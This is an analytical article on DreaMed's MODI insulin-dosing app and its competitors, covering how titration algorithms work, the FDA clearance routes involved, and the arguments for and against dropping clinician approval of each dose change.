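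DreaMed's public descriptions also leave out the glucose target, how much data MODI needs before its first recommendation, how many low readings block an increase, and where the starting doses come from. In the earlier product, a healthcare provider had to set up the treatment plan and the calculator. MODI doesn't require clinicians to configure dosing settings, so it presumably starts from the doses the patient already takes. That wouldn't work for the trial participants who are about to start insulin, so someone, or the app, has to choose their first dose.

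### Is it AI?

Software described as AI can use a trained model, which learns its behavior from data, usually from many patients, or fixed rules that a person wrote in advance. It can also combine the two, as the Bayesian app did when it fitted a model to each participant and then applied a fixed safety rule.

DreaMed has used the term since at least 2018, when the FDA authorized the first Advisor Pro for people with type 1 diabetes on pumps. Drug Discovery News described the product as using artificial intelligence to optimize insulin. Newmarker (2018), in *DreaMed Diabetes wins FDA authorization to market insulin therapy management platform*, reported that the product adapted to each person through "event-driven adaptive learning." That phrase could equally describe a trained model or fixed rules that update a few personal settings after each meal or injection. Beyond Type 1's *Next Level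 Management*, a description for patients, adds only that the algorithm looks for patterns in the data available.

The 2023 filing lists separate algorithms for injections and pumps, each with its own version number. This suggests that DreaMed releases the software in fixed versions rather than letting it retrain itself continuously, although the settings for each patient could still adapt. The FDA's rules require the developer to describe how the software generates its recommendations, so the agency should have seen the method, but the public summaries omit it. The public evidence doesn't show whether DreaMed's "AI" is a trained model, a set of fixed rules or both.

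Researchers are also testing algorithms that learn by trial and error. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that uses finger-prick readings to recommend basal and mealtime doses. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favors those that score well. The team tested its program on 101 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2. Starting with simulation is sensible because the program's early dosing mistakes could harm real patients.

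For a prescriber, the limits on the calculation matter more than its label. A clinician can check the fixed table above by hand, but not a model fitted to 4,000 readings. A clear cap on each dose change and a clear rule for low glucose would limit the harm either could cause.

### The University of Virginia algorithm

The University of Virginia has disclosed more about a similar system for basal insulin alone. *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2026) explains that the algorithm analyzes the previous two weeks of CGM data and recommends a dose once a week. Half the readings therefore come from before the latest change, so the algorithm has to track which dose the person was taking each day. Otherwise, it would attribute some of the old dose's results to the new one.

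ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Effect and Safety of a Novel CGM-Based Titration Algorithm* divides the calculation into a "titration glucose level," a personalized target and a safety feature for hypoglycemia, but gives no equations for them. The term "titration glucose level" also appears in *BASAL TITRATION WITH ADAPTIVE TARGET GLUCOSE LEVEL*, a Novo Nordisk patent application by Aradottir, Bengtsson and colleagues (2022). Novo Nordisk funded the trial, and the trial algorithm may draw on that work.

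The Virginia group and Novo Nordisk had already published a full formula for the same task in 2023. It used fasting finger-prick readings and ran only in simulation, so the algorithm in the trial may differ from it. The formula of El Fathi and colleagues begins with a model that has just two personal numbers:

predicted fasting glucose = p₀ − p₁ × I

Here I is the concentration of injected insulin in the blood, which the software calculates from the doses of the past several days. The number p₀ is the person's average fasting glucose without injected insulin, and p₁ is how far glucose falls for each unit of concentration. The software starts everyone with typical values, 150 mg/dL for p₀ and 5 for p₁. At a concentration of 6, the model predicts 150 − 5 × 6 = 120 mg/dL. If the person's readings are consistently 140, the software revises the two numbers until the predictions fit better, without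 moving them further from the typical values than the data justify.

A third number, p₂, measures how widely the readings scatter around the predictions. It makes the target personal. With a fasting goal of 72 to 90 mg/dL, the formula starts to penalize a dose for the risk of lows when

predicted fasting glucose × e^(−1.65 × p₂) < 72

The left side estimates the level that only about one reading in twenty would fall below. At the typical scatter of 0.15, the penalty begins when predicted glucose drops below about 92 mg/dL. If the scatter is twice as large, it begins at about 118. The formula also penalizes high glucose, but gives the penalty for lows 100 times the weight. People with erratic readings therefore have a higher average glucose, which keeps their lowest morning readings out of the dangerous range.

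The formula penalizes large dose changes, more heavily in people who are sensitive to insulin, and sets a hard cap on each change. In the paper's example, the cap is 15% of the dose or 1 unit, whichever is larger, so a dose of 10 units can change by up to 1.5 units and a dose of 42 by up to 6.3. Going from 10 units to 42 would take at least 11 changes, which means 11 days if the dose changes daily or 11 weeks if it changes weekly.

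El Fathi and colleagues tested the formula on 427 virtual patients and compared it with a manual rule that changed the dose by 2 units twice a week. After eight weeks, 85% of virtual patients whose dose the algorithm adjusted daily had an average fasting glucose of 80 to 130 mg/dL, compared with 49% on the manual rule. After a year, the figures were 89% for the algorithm and 92% for the manual rule, but patients on the manual rule spent 2.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 1.2% for the algorithm.

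The algorithm was also less affected by missing readings. When virtual patients took one fasting reading instead of three before each twice-weekly dose change, time below 70 rose from 2.8% to 4.5% with the hand rule, but only from 1.1% to 1.2% with the algorithm, because it kept using all the earlier readings. Even so, only 53% of patients with daily changes met the combined goals for time in range and time below 70 after a year. Most had good fasting glucose by then, so much of the remaining problem was probably at meals, which a basal algorithm can't fix.

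### The same median, a different decision

An invented rule, not MODI's or Virginia's, shows why the spread of readings matters. Under this rule, software raises basal insulin by 10% if the median glucose between midnight and 6 a.m. is above 130 mg/dL and no more than a tenth of the readings are below 80. If more than a tenth are below 70, the software looks for a cause and lowers the dose by 10% if it finds none.

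Anna and Ben both take 30 units of basal insulin, and both have a median overnight glucose of 165 mg/dL over two weeks. A tenth of Anna's readings are at or below 92, while a tenth of Ben's are at or below 68. If each extra unit lowers every overnight reading by 5 mg/dL, a 3-unit increase would lower them all by 15.

| | Anna now | Anna with 33 units | Ben now | Ben with 33 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
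| Median overnight glucose (mg/dL) | 165 | 150 | 165 | 150 |
| A tenth of readings are at or below (mg/dL) | 92 | 77 | 68 | 53 |

Anna can safely have the increase because her median glucose improves and 90% of her readings stay above 77. The rule then allows no further increase, because another 3 units would lower that 77 to 62. Her median is still above 130, so she may need a change at dinner or in another drug.

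The same increase would put a tenth of Ben's overnight readings at 53 or below, which is clinically significant hypoglycemia. Over two weeks, he would spend more than eight hours in that range, most of it while asleep. A rule based only on the median would still raise his dose.

Whole-day figures could also hide the danger. The six overnight hours are a quarter of the day, so if Ben has no lows at other times, less than 3% of all his current readings could be below 70. That is within the ADA's usual limit of 4%, even though more than a tenth of his overnight readings are too low.

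Ben's log may explain the spread. If his high nights are the ones when he forgot his basal injection, 30 units may already be too much when he remembers it. If his lows follow rapid-acting insulin at bedtime, the correction dose is the one to reduce. If the log shows neither, the invented rule cuts his basal dose to 27 units. By the same arithmetic, his lowest tenth would begin at 83 and his median would rise to 180. That median is too high to accept for long, but he can work on the cause of the swings without going dangerously low in his sleep.

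## Who approves each dose, and whether MODI is the first of its kind

People who call a dosing app "autonomous" can mean different things, because insulin treatment involves three steps. Someone chooses the starting dose and the limits on later doses, a person or program decides on each change, and a person or pump gives the insulin. For the person in the earlier example who starts at 10 units of basal insulin and needs 42, a clinician could set the starting dose and a ceiling of 50 units, an app could decide on every change in between, and the patient could inject.

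The table compares MODI with other dosing products on all three decisions. "No one" means the software issues the new dose without anyone reviewing it first.

| Product | Glucose data and insulin covered | Who sets the starting dose and limits | Who approves each change | Who gives the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| endo.digital | CGM or meter; basal and mealtime | Clinician | Clinician | Patient or pump |
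| Insulia | Fasting readings; basal only | Clinician | No one | Patient |
| Dexcom Smart Basal | CGM; basal only | Clinician | No one | Patient |
| BlueStar CGM calculator | CGM; mealtime only | Clinician, with some settings by the patient | No one; the patient requests each dose | Patient |
| d-Nav | Meter; basal, premixed or MDI | Clinician, within built-in caps | No one | Patient |
| UpDoc | Meter or CGM; basal, premixed or MDI | Clinician | No one | Patient |
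| MODI | CGM; basal or MDI | No clinician setup required | No one | Patient |
| Automated insulin delivery | CGM; rapid-acting insulin | Varies by system | No one | Pump |

Most of these products already work without a clinician approving each change. MODI differs from the other injection apps in the third column.

### Apps that start from a clinician's plan

Insulia is one of the simpler designs. According to *Insulia Digital Therapeutic*, a listing from ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, a clinician creates the treatment plan and the patient unlocks the app with a code. The patient enters a fasting reading each day and gets a basal dose. The clinician can follow the patient's progress on a website and intervene. Insulia is not for people who also take mealtime insulin.

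Dexcom Smart Basal is closer to MODI. The FDA cleared it on 18 November 2025, ten months before DreaMed's announcement. According to Innolitics (2025), it calculates a daily basal dose from CGM readings and logged injections and, like MODI, excludes anyone on rapid-acting insulin. Dexcom (2025) says it is for people who take one basal insulin, glargine U-100, and wear the company's G7 15 Day sensor. A clinician chooses the first dose and how much the app should cut the dose after low glucose. Once glucose is consistently within the target range, the patient gets a final dose and the program ends.

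Smart Basal has no further adjustment to make for the patient in the earlier example, who wakes at 115 mg/dL on 42 units but runs high after dinner. The patient would have to stop using it on starting a dinner injection. MODI's indication covers treatment both before and after that injection is added.

Welldoc's BlueStar app includes a calculator for single mealtime doses. In August 2023, the FDA cleared a version that uses CGM readings. Innolitics (2023) lists its inputs as the carbohydrates in the meal, the latest CGM reading, how fast glucose is rising or falling, physical activity and, optionally, the insulin still active from earlier doses. The calculator combines these with settings such as the carbohydrate ratio. If that ratio is wrong, the calculator will repeat the error at every meal, whereas MODI is supposed to correct the plan itself.

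Welldoc has also sold software that adjusts insulin doses. Welldoc (2021) announced a clearance for adjusting bolus and premixed insulin in type 2 diabetes, in addition to a June 2020 clearance for basal insulin.

Pumps automate insulin delivery the most. The FDA says the software of one system, iLet, "independently determines and commands" basal, correction and meal doses, although the user still announces meals. Adults with type 2 diabetes have a growing choice of such systems, and Bellini reported in October 2026 that another, twiist, had just been cleared for type 2. A pump delivers a wrong dose by itself, whereas a patient using an app has a chance to notice that the dinner dose has jumped from 10 units to 40, though probably not that it has gone from 10 to 13.

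### d-Nav sent doses directly to patients in 2019

The most important precedent for MODI is d-Nav, from Hygieia, a company in Livonia, Michigan. d-Nav began as a handheld device with a built-in glucose meter. NICE, which advises the health service in England, reported in its briefing *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022) that clinics in Northern Ireland had used the device since 2013. The phone app that replaced the device runs the same dosing software.

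The FDA received Hygieia's application in July 2018 and cleared the app on 4 February 2019, according to the agency's database. The app sends changed doses to the patient "without concurrence from the prescriber," according to the clearance summary reproduced in Innolitics' *d-Nav System* (2019).

The FDA cleared d-Nav by comparing it with an earlier device, My Insulin Doser. That dose calculator has an FDA file number from 2008, and patients could use it at home on a computer or a Palm Pilot, a pocket organizer from before smartphones. The FDA found the two equivalent based on software, cybersecurity and usability tests of d-Nav. The clearance summary contains no clinical trial data, although researchers had run a randomized trial of the handheld version of d-Nav.

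The 2019 clearance covers four regimens: basal insulin alone, premixed insulin twice a day, and MDI with or without carbohydrate counting. MODI's indication is narrower in that it does not mention premixed insulin.

Only clinicians trained in d-Nav may set it up. They enter the type of insulin, the treatment plan, the starting doses and a threshold for the total daily dose. For MDI, they also enter a starting figure for how far one unit lowers glucose and, for patients who count carbohydrates, a starting carbohydrate ratio.

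From then on, the patient enters a glucose reading before each injection and gets a dose. The software aims for a fixed glucose range, such as 80 to 130 mg/dL. It raises doses at most once a week, based on the week's average glucose at the same time of day, but can lower a dose after a single low reading. If the breakfast dose causes a low, the software reduces the next day's breakfast dose.

d-Nav limits each change to 20% of the dose, or 30% for increases on MDI, with a further cap in units. The person on basal insulin alone who needs to get from 10 units to 42 would need eight increases of 20%, so d-Nav would take at least eight weeks, compared with about seven under the ADA's rule of 2 units every three days. The software also stops adjusting if the patient's actual doses differ too much from its recommendations, or if the daily total passes the clinician's threshold.

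The FDA summary mentions only blood glucose meters as the source of readings. NICE says patients can also enter a CGM reading. Either way, d-Nav uses one reading per injection, about four a day on MDI. In the earlier example, it would have no record of Ben's overnight lows unless he woke up and tested.

It is harder to establish whether patients can still get d-Nav, though the answer doesn't affect which product came first. The *DTx Product Profile* from the Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade association, lists the app as available by prescription and covered by Medicare, Medicaid and most commercial insurers. The page has a 2026 copyright line but is otherwise undated. ADCES's *d-Nav Technology By Hygieia* also lists the app. Directories can keep listing products that are no longer available, so a clinic that wants to prescribe d-Nav should first ask Hygieia whether it is enrolling new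 patients.

### UpDoc can use CGM readings too

UpDoc, a more recent rival, gets less attention in the coverage of MODI. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, with d-Nav as its predicate, and the company introduced it publicly on 25 June 2026, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). Patients report their readings, meals, injections and symptoms by voice or text to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that a fixed algorithm, not the language model, calculates the dose under a plan the patient's own doctor defines.

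The FDA (2025) clearance file for UpDoc lists basal insulin, premixed insulin and MDI, and the app can receive readings from a connected meter or a CGM. Going by that file, an app that accepts CGM data and covers both of MODI's regimens had clearance nine months before DreaMed's announcement.

The clinician, however, has much more to decide with UpDoc than with MODI, including the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rule for changing the dose, and the instructions for high or low glucose. These choices affect how quickly the dose can rise. UpDoc allows increases every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, with a default limit of 20% per change. At that limit, going from 10 units to 42 would take eight increases, or 24 days at the shortest interval and 80 at the longest.

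UpDoc also seems to use CGM data differently from MODI. It records each glucose value as fasting, before a meal or after a meal, which suggests that it works from individual readings. Pennic says MODI's algorithm works from the whole CGM curve.

### What MODI is first at

Companies in this field claim many firsts, which can all be true if each claim is narrow enough. Hygieia (2019) called d-Nav the first insulin app able to titrate all types of regimens for people with type 2 diabetes. DreaMed's Advisor Pro was the first decision support system cleared to help clinicians treat patients on either pumps or injections, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's DreaMed gets FDA clearance for diabetes solution*. Welldoc told The Hospitalist that it had the first CGM-informed bolus calculator designed for adults on MDI. Dexcom called Smart Basal the "first and only" CGM-integrated optimizer for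 basal insulin.

Some claims that MODI is the first of its kind are too broad. Pennic's article calls it the first mobile app to deliver autonomous dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject, but d-Nav did that seven years earlier. The article's headline calls MODI the first CGM-driven app for optimizing injected insulin in type 2 diabetes, but Smart Basal already fit that description.

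DreaMed's own claim is more precise because it specifies both regimens, but it refers only to "glucose-monitoring data." Finger-prick meter readings are glucose-monitoring data in the ordinary sense, so d-Nav fits the description. Welldoc's titration clearances from 2020 and 2021 may fit it too, depending on how much a clinician has to do.

If DreaMed meant continuous monitoring, d-Nav is no longer a counterexample to the claim that MODI is first, but UpDoc still is. DreaMed could fairly reply that UpDoc applies a rule the doctor chose and doesn't need a CGM, so it doesn't optimize doses from CGM data in the same sense. Readers of the press release would have no way of knowing about that distinction.

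The narrowest version of the claim holds against every product in the table: MODI is the first FDA-cleared app that uses CGM data to send dose changes to adults with type 2 diabetes, on basal insulin alone or MDI, without a clinician configuring the doses first. Smart Basal covers only basal insulin, and d-Nav is built around single glucose readings. Smart Basal, d-Nav and UpDoc all need a clinician to set them up.

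The claim depends largely on the absence of setup, which needs better evidence. The Jerusalem Post reports that a physician doesn't have to configure initial settings. Pennic writes that clinicians don't have to configure "rigid upfront dosing parameters," which could leave room for a few optional ones. Both articles follow the company's announcement closely. The instructions for use should show what, if anything, a prescriber can enter.

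### The case for removing clinician approval

In 2021 The Jerusalem Post quoted Atlas, DreaMed's chief executive, as saying the United States had more than 41,000 adults for every endocrinologist. With roughly 260 million adults, that implies about 6,300 endocrinologists. DreaMed counts eight million people who inject insulin, or about 1,270 for each endocrinologist. If an endocrinologist approved one change a week for each patient and spent five minutes on each, the work would take more than 100 hours a week.

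Primary care clinicians treat most of these patients, often without a specialist to consult. Atlas pointed out in DreaMed's March release that endocrinologists treat only a minority. But primary care is backlogged too, and each suggestion that needs approval adds a message to clinicians' inboxes. Pennic presents removing the approval step as relief for inboxes that are already overwhelmed.

Waiting for approval also slows titration. If software recommends an increase after each full week on the current dose, and the clinic takes four days to approve it, eight increases take 88 days instead of 56. Reductions are delayed too. In the earlier example, the rule would cut Ben's basal dose from 30 units to 27 because of his overnight lows. With a four-day wait, he would spend four more nights on the dose that may be causing them.

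NICE asked three experts about d-Nav, two of whom knew the handheld version. Two said patients currently get dosing advice only at reviews every 6 or 12 months. One thought d-Nav could replace the usual way of optimizing insulin without more staff, so clinics could see patients less often and use the appointments for other parts of their care.

Some patients also want an AI assistant that can adjust medication doses as their data change. After the UpDoc announcement, Halle Tecco, an investor who has asthma, wrote about the potential of such an assistant, according to Digital Health Insights.

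However, there is little evidence that automation saves staff time. NICE found no published evidence for Hygieia's claim that d-Nav lets clinics treat more people without extra appointments. One of its experts said some users need extra encouragement to use the service consistently and safely, which creates more contact with professionals. In a British pilot study of the handheld device, 19 of 122 people dropped out for reasons related to being unable to use it correctly.

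Software is not necessarily cheaper, either. Hygieia proposed charging the British health service about £100 per person per month for d-Nav. NICE put a remote appointment with a specialist nurse at £39, so a year of d-Nav would cost as much as 30 such appointments, more than one every two weeks. Supporters of automation can answer that a clinic may be unable to hire a nurse even if it has the money.

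### The case for keeping a clinician involved

The main argument for clinician approval is that a clinician may know something the software doesn't. The entry criteria for DreaMed's own trial give many examples. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the trial excludes people who have recently taken or plan to take steroid tablets or injections, people expecting major surgery, and people who have had more than one episode of severe hypoglycemia in six months. It also excludes those with unstable kidney disease or an eating disorder if the investigator thinks the risk is unacceptable. Participants' doses of other glucose-lowering drugs must be stable. An investigator must also judge each participant suitable for automatic insulin guidance and able to operate the devices.

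These checks happen before a patient starts using the app, but the patient's circumstances can change later. Suppose someone using a dosing app takes prednisone, a steroid, for ten days. Their glucose rises, and the app raises their insulin doses. When they stop taking prednisone, those doses are too high until the app adjusts them. A clinician who knew about the prescription could have planned for the day it ended.

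This argument assumes that the clinician knows about the prednisone. Another doctor may have prescribed it, and a clinician who approves doses from a glucose chart would see the same unexplained rise that the software detects. Only the patient is certain to know. UpDoc asks patients about symptoms, and if they report one that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, it locks and tells them to seek medical attention. An app could ask about new medicines in the same way.

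Approval is also supposed to catch the software's mistakes. A clinician who sees a dinner dose go from 10 units to 20 would probably stop it. But the check may be less reliable in practice, because someone who approves dozens of sensible suggestions a day will tend to stop reading them closely. In a comparison based on 32 patients, DreaMed's earlier algorithm did about as well as experts at choosing which way to change a dose, so a reviewer would seldom have reason to object. The check is meant to catch rare errors, though, and a comparison that small could easily miss them.

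Even companies that stopped requiring approval of each dose still have staff who support patients. According to the Digital Therapeutics Alliance, Hygieia's care specialists monitor d-Nav users' data and contact them regularly. One of NICE's experts thought that patients would still need professional support to use d-Nav safely. That is a reason to give patients someone to call and to have someone watch for problems, but neither requires a person to approve every dose change.

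An app can also involve a clinician only when something looks wrong. d-Nav stops at the clinician's threshold for the total daily dose. UpDoc allows daily dose reductions but refers the case to the clinician if the dose keeps falling. A clinic could also require approval for increases and allow reductions immediately, since a delayed increase usually does less harm than a delayed reduction.

Like d-Nav, MODI changes doses without a clinician's approval, but it also drops the clinician's setup. Speed and scale are much weaker reasons for dropping the setup than for dropping the approval, because choosing a maximum dose takes a few minutes, once, and doesn't delay later changes. The best reason to skip the setup is that a busy family doctor may get it wrong. A maximum that is too low would stop titration early, and a mistyped starting dose could be dangerous. An algorithm that starts from the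 patient's recorded doses avoids both problems, provided the record is right and the algorithm's unpublished limits are sound. A prescriber who wants a maximum can still write one down for the patient, with an instruction to call before injecting more.

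## How the FDA reviews a dosing app

DreaMed hasn't published the limits on MODI's dose changes, but the FDA should have seen them before it cleared the app. The rest of the agency's review depended on the route MODI took to market and on what DreaMed had already filed for its earlier products.

### What a 510(k) clearance establishes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as bandages, and class III covers the riskiest, such as artificial heart valves. A class III device usually needs premarket approval, which requires the company to prove that the device is safe and effective using evidence about that device. DreaMed's earlier products are in class II, and most class II devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) route.

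For a 510(k), the company compares its product with a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that this doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company doesn't have to show that the new device is better than the predicate or a written titration rule.

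A new device can differ a fair amount from its predicate. Dexcom's predicate for Smart Basal was Welldoc's BlueStar calculator, according to Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal*. Smart Basal covers only basal insulin and BlueStar only mealtime insulin, but the FDA treated their intended use as the same because both calculate insulin doses from CGM values.

The FDA told Dexcom in its letter that clearance doesn't mean the company is following other federal rules. Dexcom must still register the product, label it truthfully, follow manufacturing rules and report adverse events. FDA rules also prohibit companies from implying that 510(k) clearance is official approval, so it is wrong to call MODI "FDA-approved".

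A new kind of device has no predicate, so it falls into class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. Its maker can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA weighs the device's benefits against its risks and, if class II is enough, creates a category with its own special controls. Later devices in that category can then use the 510(k) route. DreaMed's Advisor Pro went through this process in 2018, which created the category "insulin therapy adjustment device" (21 CFR 862.1358).

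### DreaMed's record from 2018 to 2026

| FDA decision | What was new | Evidence in the public file |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2018, De Novo DEN170043 | Advice to clinicians on pump settings for people aged 6 to 64 with type 1 diabetes | 9 experts and 15 patients' data; 6 patients against 7 controls; simulated use |
| 18 July 2019, K191370 | Finger-prick readings could replace CGM data | 17 experts and 15 patients' data |
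| 28 August 2020, K201476 | No upper age limit | An assessment of clinical impact |
| 28 September 2021, K210561 | Injections, type 2 diabetes and a mealtime dose calculator | 36 experts and 32 patients' data; usability tests |
| 3 October 2023, K232722 | Fixed-meal and meal-size plans; direct data upload | Software tests, no clinical data |
| By 28 September 2026, MODI | Doses sent directly to adults with type 2 diabetes | No public summary found |

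For each clearance from 2019 to 2023, DreaMed used its own previous version as the predicate. None of the steps was very large, but together they opened the software to a broader range of patients. Under the 2018 decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, patients had to use a pump, wear a CGM and take no other glucose-lowering drugs. Three years later, a clinician could use the software for a 70-year-old with type 2 diabetes who injected insulin, took metformin and pricked a finger three times a day. The only patients in these files who followed the algorithm's advice were six people at a children's hospital, all with type 1 diabetes and insulin pumps.

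The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for 2020 gives especially little detail. It mentions an acceptable "Clinical Impact Assessment" for removing the age limit but doesn't describe it. The omission matters because older people are generally more vulnerable to severe hypoglycemia.

According to the FDA decision summary for 2021, the minimum number of finger-prick readings fell from four a day, at least 160 minutes apart, to three a day, at least 210 minutes apart. DreaMed's own summary left out this minimum. The software still used 21 days of data. MODI's current trial starts with two weeks of standard therapy, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, so either MODI can make its first recommendation from less than 21 days of data or participants wait at least another week for one.

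The 2023 review took 28 days. DreaMed used a Special 510(k), a faster route for changes to a company's own device. According to Innolitics, DreaMed argued that the previous version already handled separate meal and correction doses, so adding fixed meals and meal sizes created no new risks. If the set doses in the MODI trial come from those options, DreaMed added them to its algorithm based on software testing alone, although it may have filed clinical evidence for them in its MODI submission.

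### What the special controls require

The FDA identified five risks in 2018: wrong or extreme dose changes, misread results, misunderstanding of when to use the device, insecure data transmission and corrupted data. It matched these risks to the special controls only in broad groups, so the right-hand column below is partly inferred from what each control would catch.

| What the company must do | What this guards against |
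|---|---|
| Specify which data the software needs, how many readings and over how long | Doses calculated from too little data |
| Describe the recommendations and how the software produces them | Faults in the method that a few test cases might miss |
| Provide robust data that the recommendations are clinically valid | Doses that leave glucose too low or too high |
| Justify how accurate CGMs and other data sources must be | Sensor errors that become dosing errors |
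| Secure the data and check that they arrive intact | Tampering and corrupted or lost readings |
| Show that users understand the recommendations | A patient or clinician who misreads a dose |
| Reduce dosing errors and limit the harm from those that remain | Extreme dose changes |
| Keep the device out of automated insulin dosing | Errors that reach the patient with no one acting on the dose |
| Name the compatible insulins in the labeling | Insulin that acts faster or slower than the algorithm assumes |
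| Describe suitable monitors and pumps in the labeling | Data from unsuitable equipment |
| List all required data and all types of recommendation in the labeling | Missing data and wrong expectations |
| Explain limitations and how to avoid disruptions in the labeling | Errors in particular situations, such as travel |

The FDA's example of a disruption is travel across time zones. Suppose a patient flies from New York to Los Angeles, and the phone switches to local time but the glucose data stay on New York time. The software would then match an injection logged at 7 p.m. with readings taken at 4 p.m. Los Angeles time, and it might judge the dinner dose by glucose from before dinner.

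Sensor accuracy matters for a similar reason. DreaMed's 2018 labeling recommended against using Advisor Pro for patients on drugs that can distort CGM readings, and gave the painkiller acetaminophen as an example. If a drug falsely raises the readings, the software may recommend more insulin than the patient needs.

The special controls set no minimum number of trial participants, no required sensor accuracy and no maximum dose change. The company proposes these, and the FDA's reviewers decide whether they are good enough for the device. This is how the same regulation could cover both a device studied in real patients and one cleared with no new clinical data. If the FDA placed MODI in this category, a prescriber could learn from its clearance which topics DreaMed had to address, but little about how strong the evidence was.

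### Why an app that recommends doses can comply

The ban on "implementing automated insulin dosing" does not appear to cover MODI, because the FDA uses that term for pump systems such as iLet, in which software both chooses and delivers the dose.

MODI stops short of delivering insulin, because the patient has to inject it. If the app sent the dose directly to a pump, it would break the rule. A connected pen that set its own dial from the app would be harder to classify, because the patient would still have to press the button.

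The regulation covers who carries out the dose but doesn't require a clinician to approve it. Innolitics lists the BlueStar calculator, which gives mealtime doses to patients, under the same regulation, and Smart Basal followed in 2025. DreaMed could therefore remove the clinician's approval without asking the FDA to change the special controls.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for that exemption. An app that tells a patient to change an insulin dose is a medical device, and the FDA has cleared such apps when companies satisfied its reviewers.

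### From clinician review to none

The requirement for clinician review came from the conditions of use for DreaMed's own product, Advisor Pro. In 2018, Advisor Pro was not allowed to send recommendations to patients until a healthcare professional had reviewed and approved them. The condition remained through 2021, when it specified a certified professional "who considers the entire clinical status of the patient." MODI sends its doses without that review.

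This changes more than the labeling, because the FDA had relied on the review in its safety reasoning. When it considered the danger of inaccurate glucose data in 2018, the first protection it listed was that advice went to the provider, who could reject it. It also noted that the provider could change or delete any recommendation before the patient saw it. The other protections were limits on dose changes, a filter for invalid data, clear labeling, and the CGM, which gives patients feedback if a dose is wrong.

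MODI works without the clinician's check, so its built-in limits and data filter matter more. The CGM helps only if it is accurate. If a faulty sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, a true fasting glucose of 100 appears as 140, and the software may raise the basal dose. When glucose then falls to 75, the sensor shows 115, which looks safe. The patient would discover the problem only through symptoms or a finger-prick test. A clinician looking at the same chart might also miss it, but could ask how the patient felt.

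The earlier conditions also show that the algorithm could not detect changes in other diabetes drugs. From 2018 to 2020, Advisor Pro was not for anyone taking a glucose-lowering drug other than insulin. The 2021 version allowed these drugs but was not recommended for patients who changed them or their doses, because the algorithm was designed on the assumption that everything except insulin stayed stable. This restriction is awkward in type 2 diabetes because clinicians usually start GLP-1 drugs at a low dose and raise it over several months. If MODI relies on the same assumption, a prescriber who increases semaglutide may need to pause the app or lower the insulin dose. The instructions for use should cover these drug changes.

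The FDA also worried in 2018 that clinicians would rely too heavily on the software without considering the patient's situation. With MODI, the risk is that patients will rely too heavily on the app.

DreaMed may have supplied much stronger evidence for MODI than for the earlier products, or the FDA may have relied on experience with a patient-facing predicate. The public record doesn't show which. If DreaMed added little to the earlier evidence, that evidence would be a weak basis for removing the clinician.

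### What agreement with experts proves

Most of that earlier evidence came from comparing the algorithm with specialists. In 2018, nine physicians, three each from centers in Germany, Israel and Slovenia, received three weeks of data from the same 15 children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. Each physician recommended changes to the basal rate, carbohydrate ratio and correction factor but did not treat the patients. The algorithm's recommendations were generally similar to the physicians' for the basal rate and carbohydrate ratio but differed for the correction factor. The physicians also differed from one another.

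The 2019 study used finger-prick readings instead and recruited 17 physicians from 11 countries. According to Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*, DreaMed compared how well the physicians agreed with one another, across all 136 pairs, with how well the algorithm agreed with each of them. In the 2021 study in the FDA clearance file, which covered people who inject insulin, the algorithm again had to agree with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

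That standard is easier to meet than it sounds when experts disagree. Suppose ten experts review one patient's dinner dose, and six would raise it, three would leave it alone and one would lower it. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 15 agree on raising the dose and 3 agree on leaving it alone, so the experts agree with one another 40% of the time. An algorithm that recommends raising the dose agrees with six of the ten experts, or 60%.

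On this measure, the algorithm scores higher than the average expert just by picking the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the patient's glucose is high because of missed injections, for example, the three experts who would leave the dose alone are right, but the algorithm still scores higher than they do because it agrees with the majority.

Averages can also hide a serious error. Suppose experts agree with one another 70% of the time across 15 patients. An algorithm that agrees with them 75% of the time on 14 patients and never on the fifteenth would also average 70%, even though it gives the fifteenth patient advice that none of the experts would give.

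Rare errors are even harder to find in a small sample. Even if all 32 sets of advice in the 2021 study had been safe, the true rate of dangerous advice could have been as high as about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. A much lower rate would still be unacceptable for an app that repeatedly changes doses for thousands of people.

These studies show that DreaMed's algorithm generally moved doses in the same direction as specialists would. That is useful, particularly to family doctors who have no specialist to ask. Agreement on direction was a reasonable test for software whose advice a clinician would check, but it is much less convincing for software that sends doses straight to patients. Such software needs evidence about the size of each change, the worst recommendations and, above all, what happens to patients' glucose when they follow the advice.

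### Six patients against seven

The 2018 file contains one study of that last kind. At a children's hospital in Israel, researchers paired and randomized patients. Physicians used Advisor Pro to guide treatment for six patients, while an expert physician guided treatment for seven controls. Each patient received two rounds of recommendations, and the researchers compared glucose before and during the six-week intervention. Compared with the controls, the Advisor Pro group gained time in range and spent less time below 70 mg/dL. DreaMed reported no serious adverse events in either group.

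Results from such small groups can easily mislead. If one of six patients gains 30 percentage points of time in range and the other five don't change, the group's average rises by 5 points, or more than an hour a day. The FDA wrote that the size, length, design and chosen measures ruled out definitive conclusions about short- or long-term benefits for glucose control.

The FDA authorized the product anyway, partly because automated analysis could save clinicians time and let patients have their pump settings adjusted more often. It also concluded that, with the safeguards in place, the risks should be no greater than those of adjusting a pump without the software. The decision was sensible for a tool used by specialists, but it did not cover how safely an adult with type 2 diabetes could use the advice alone.

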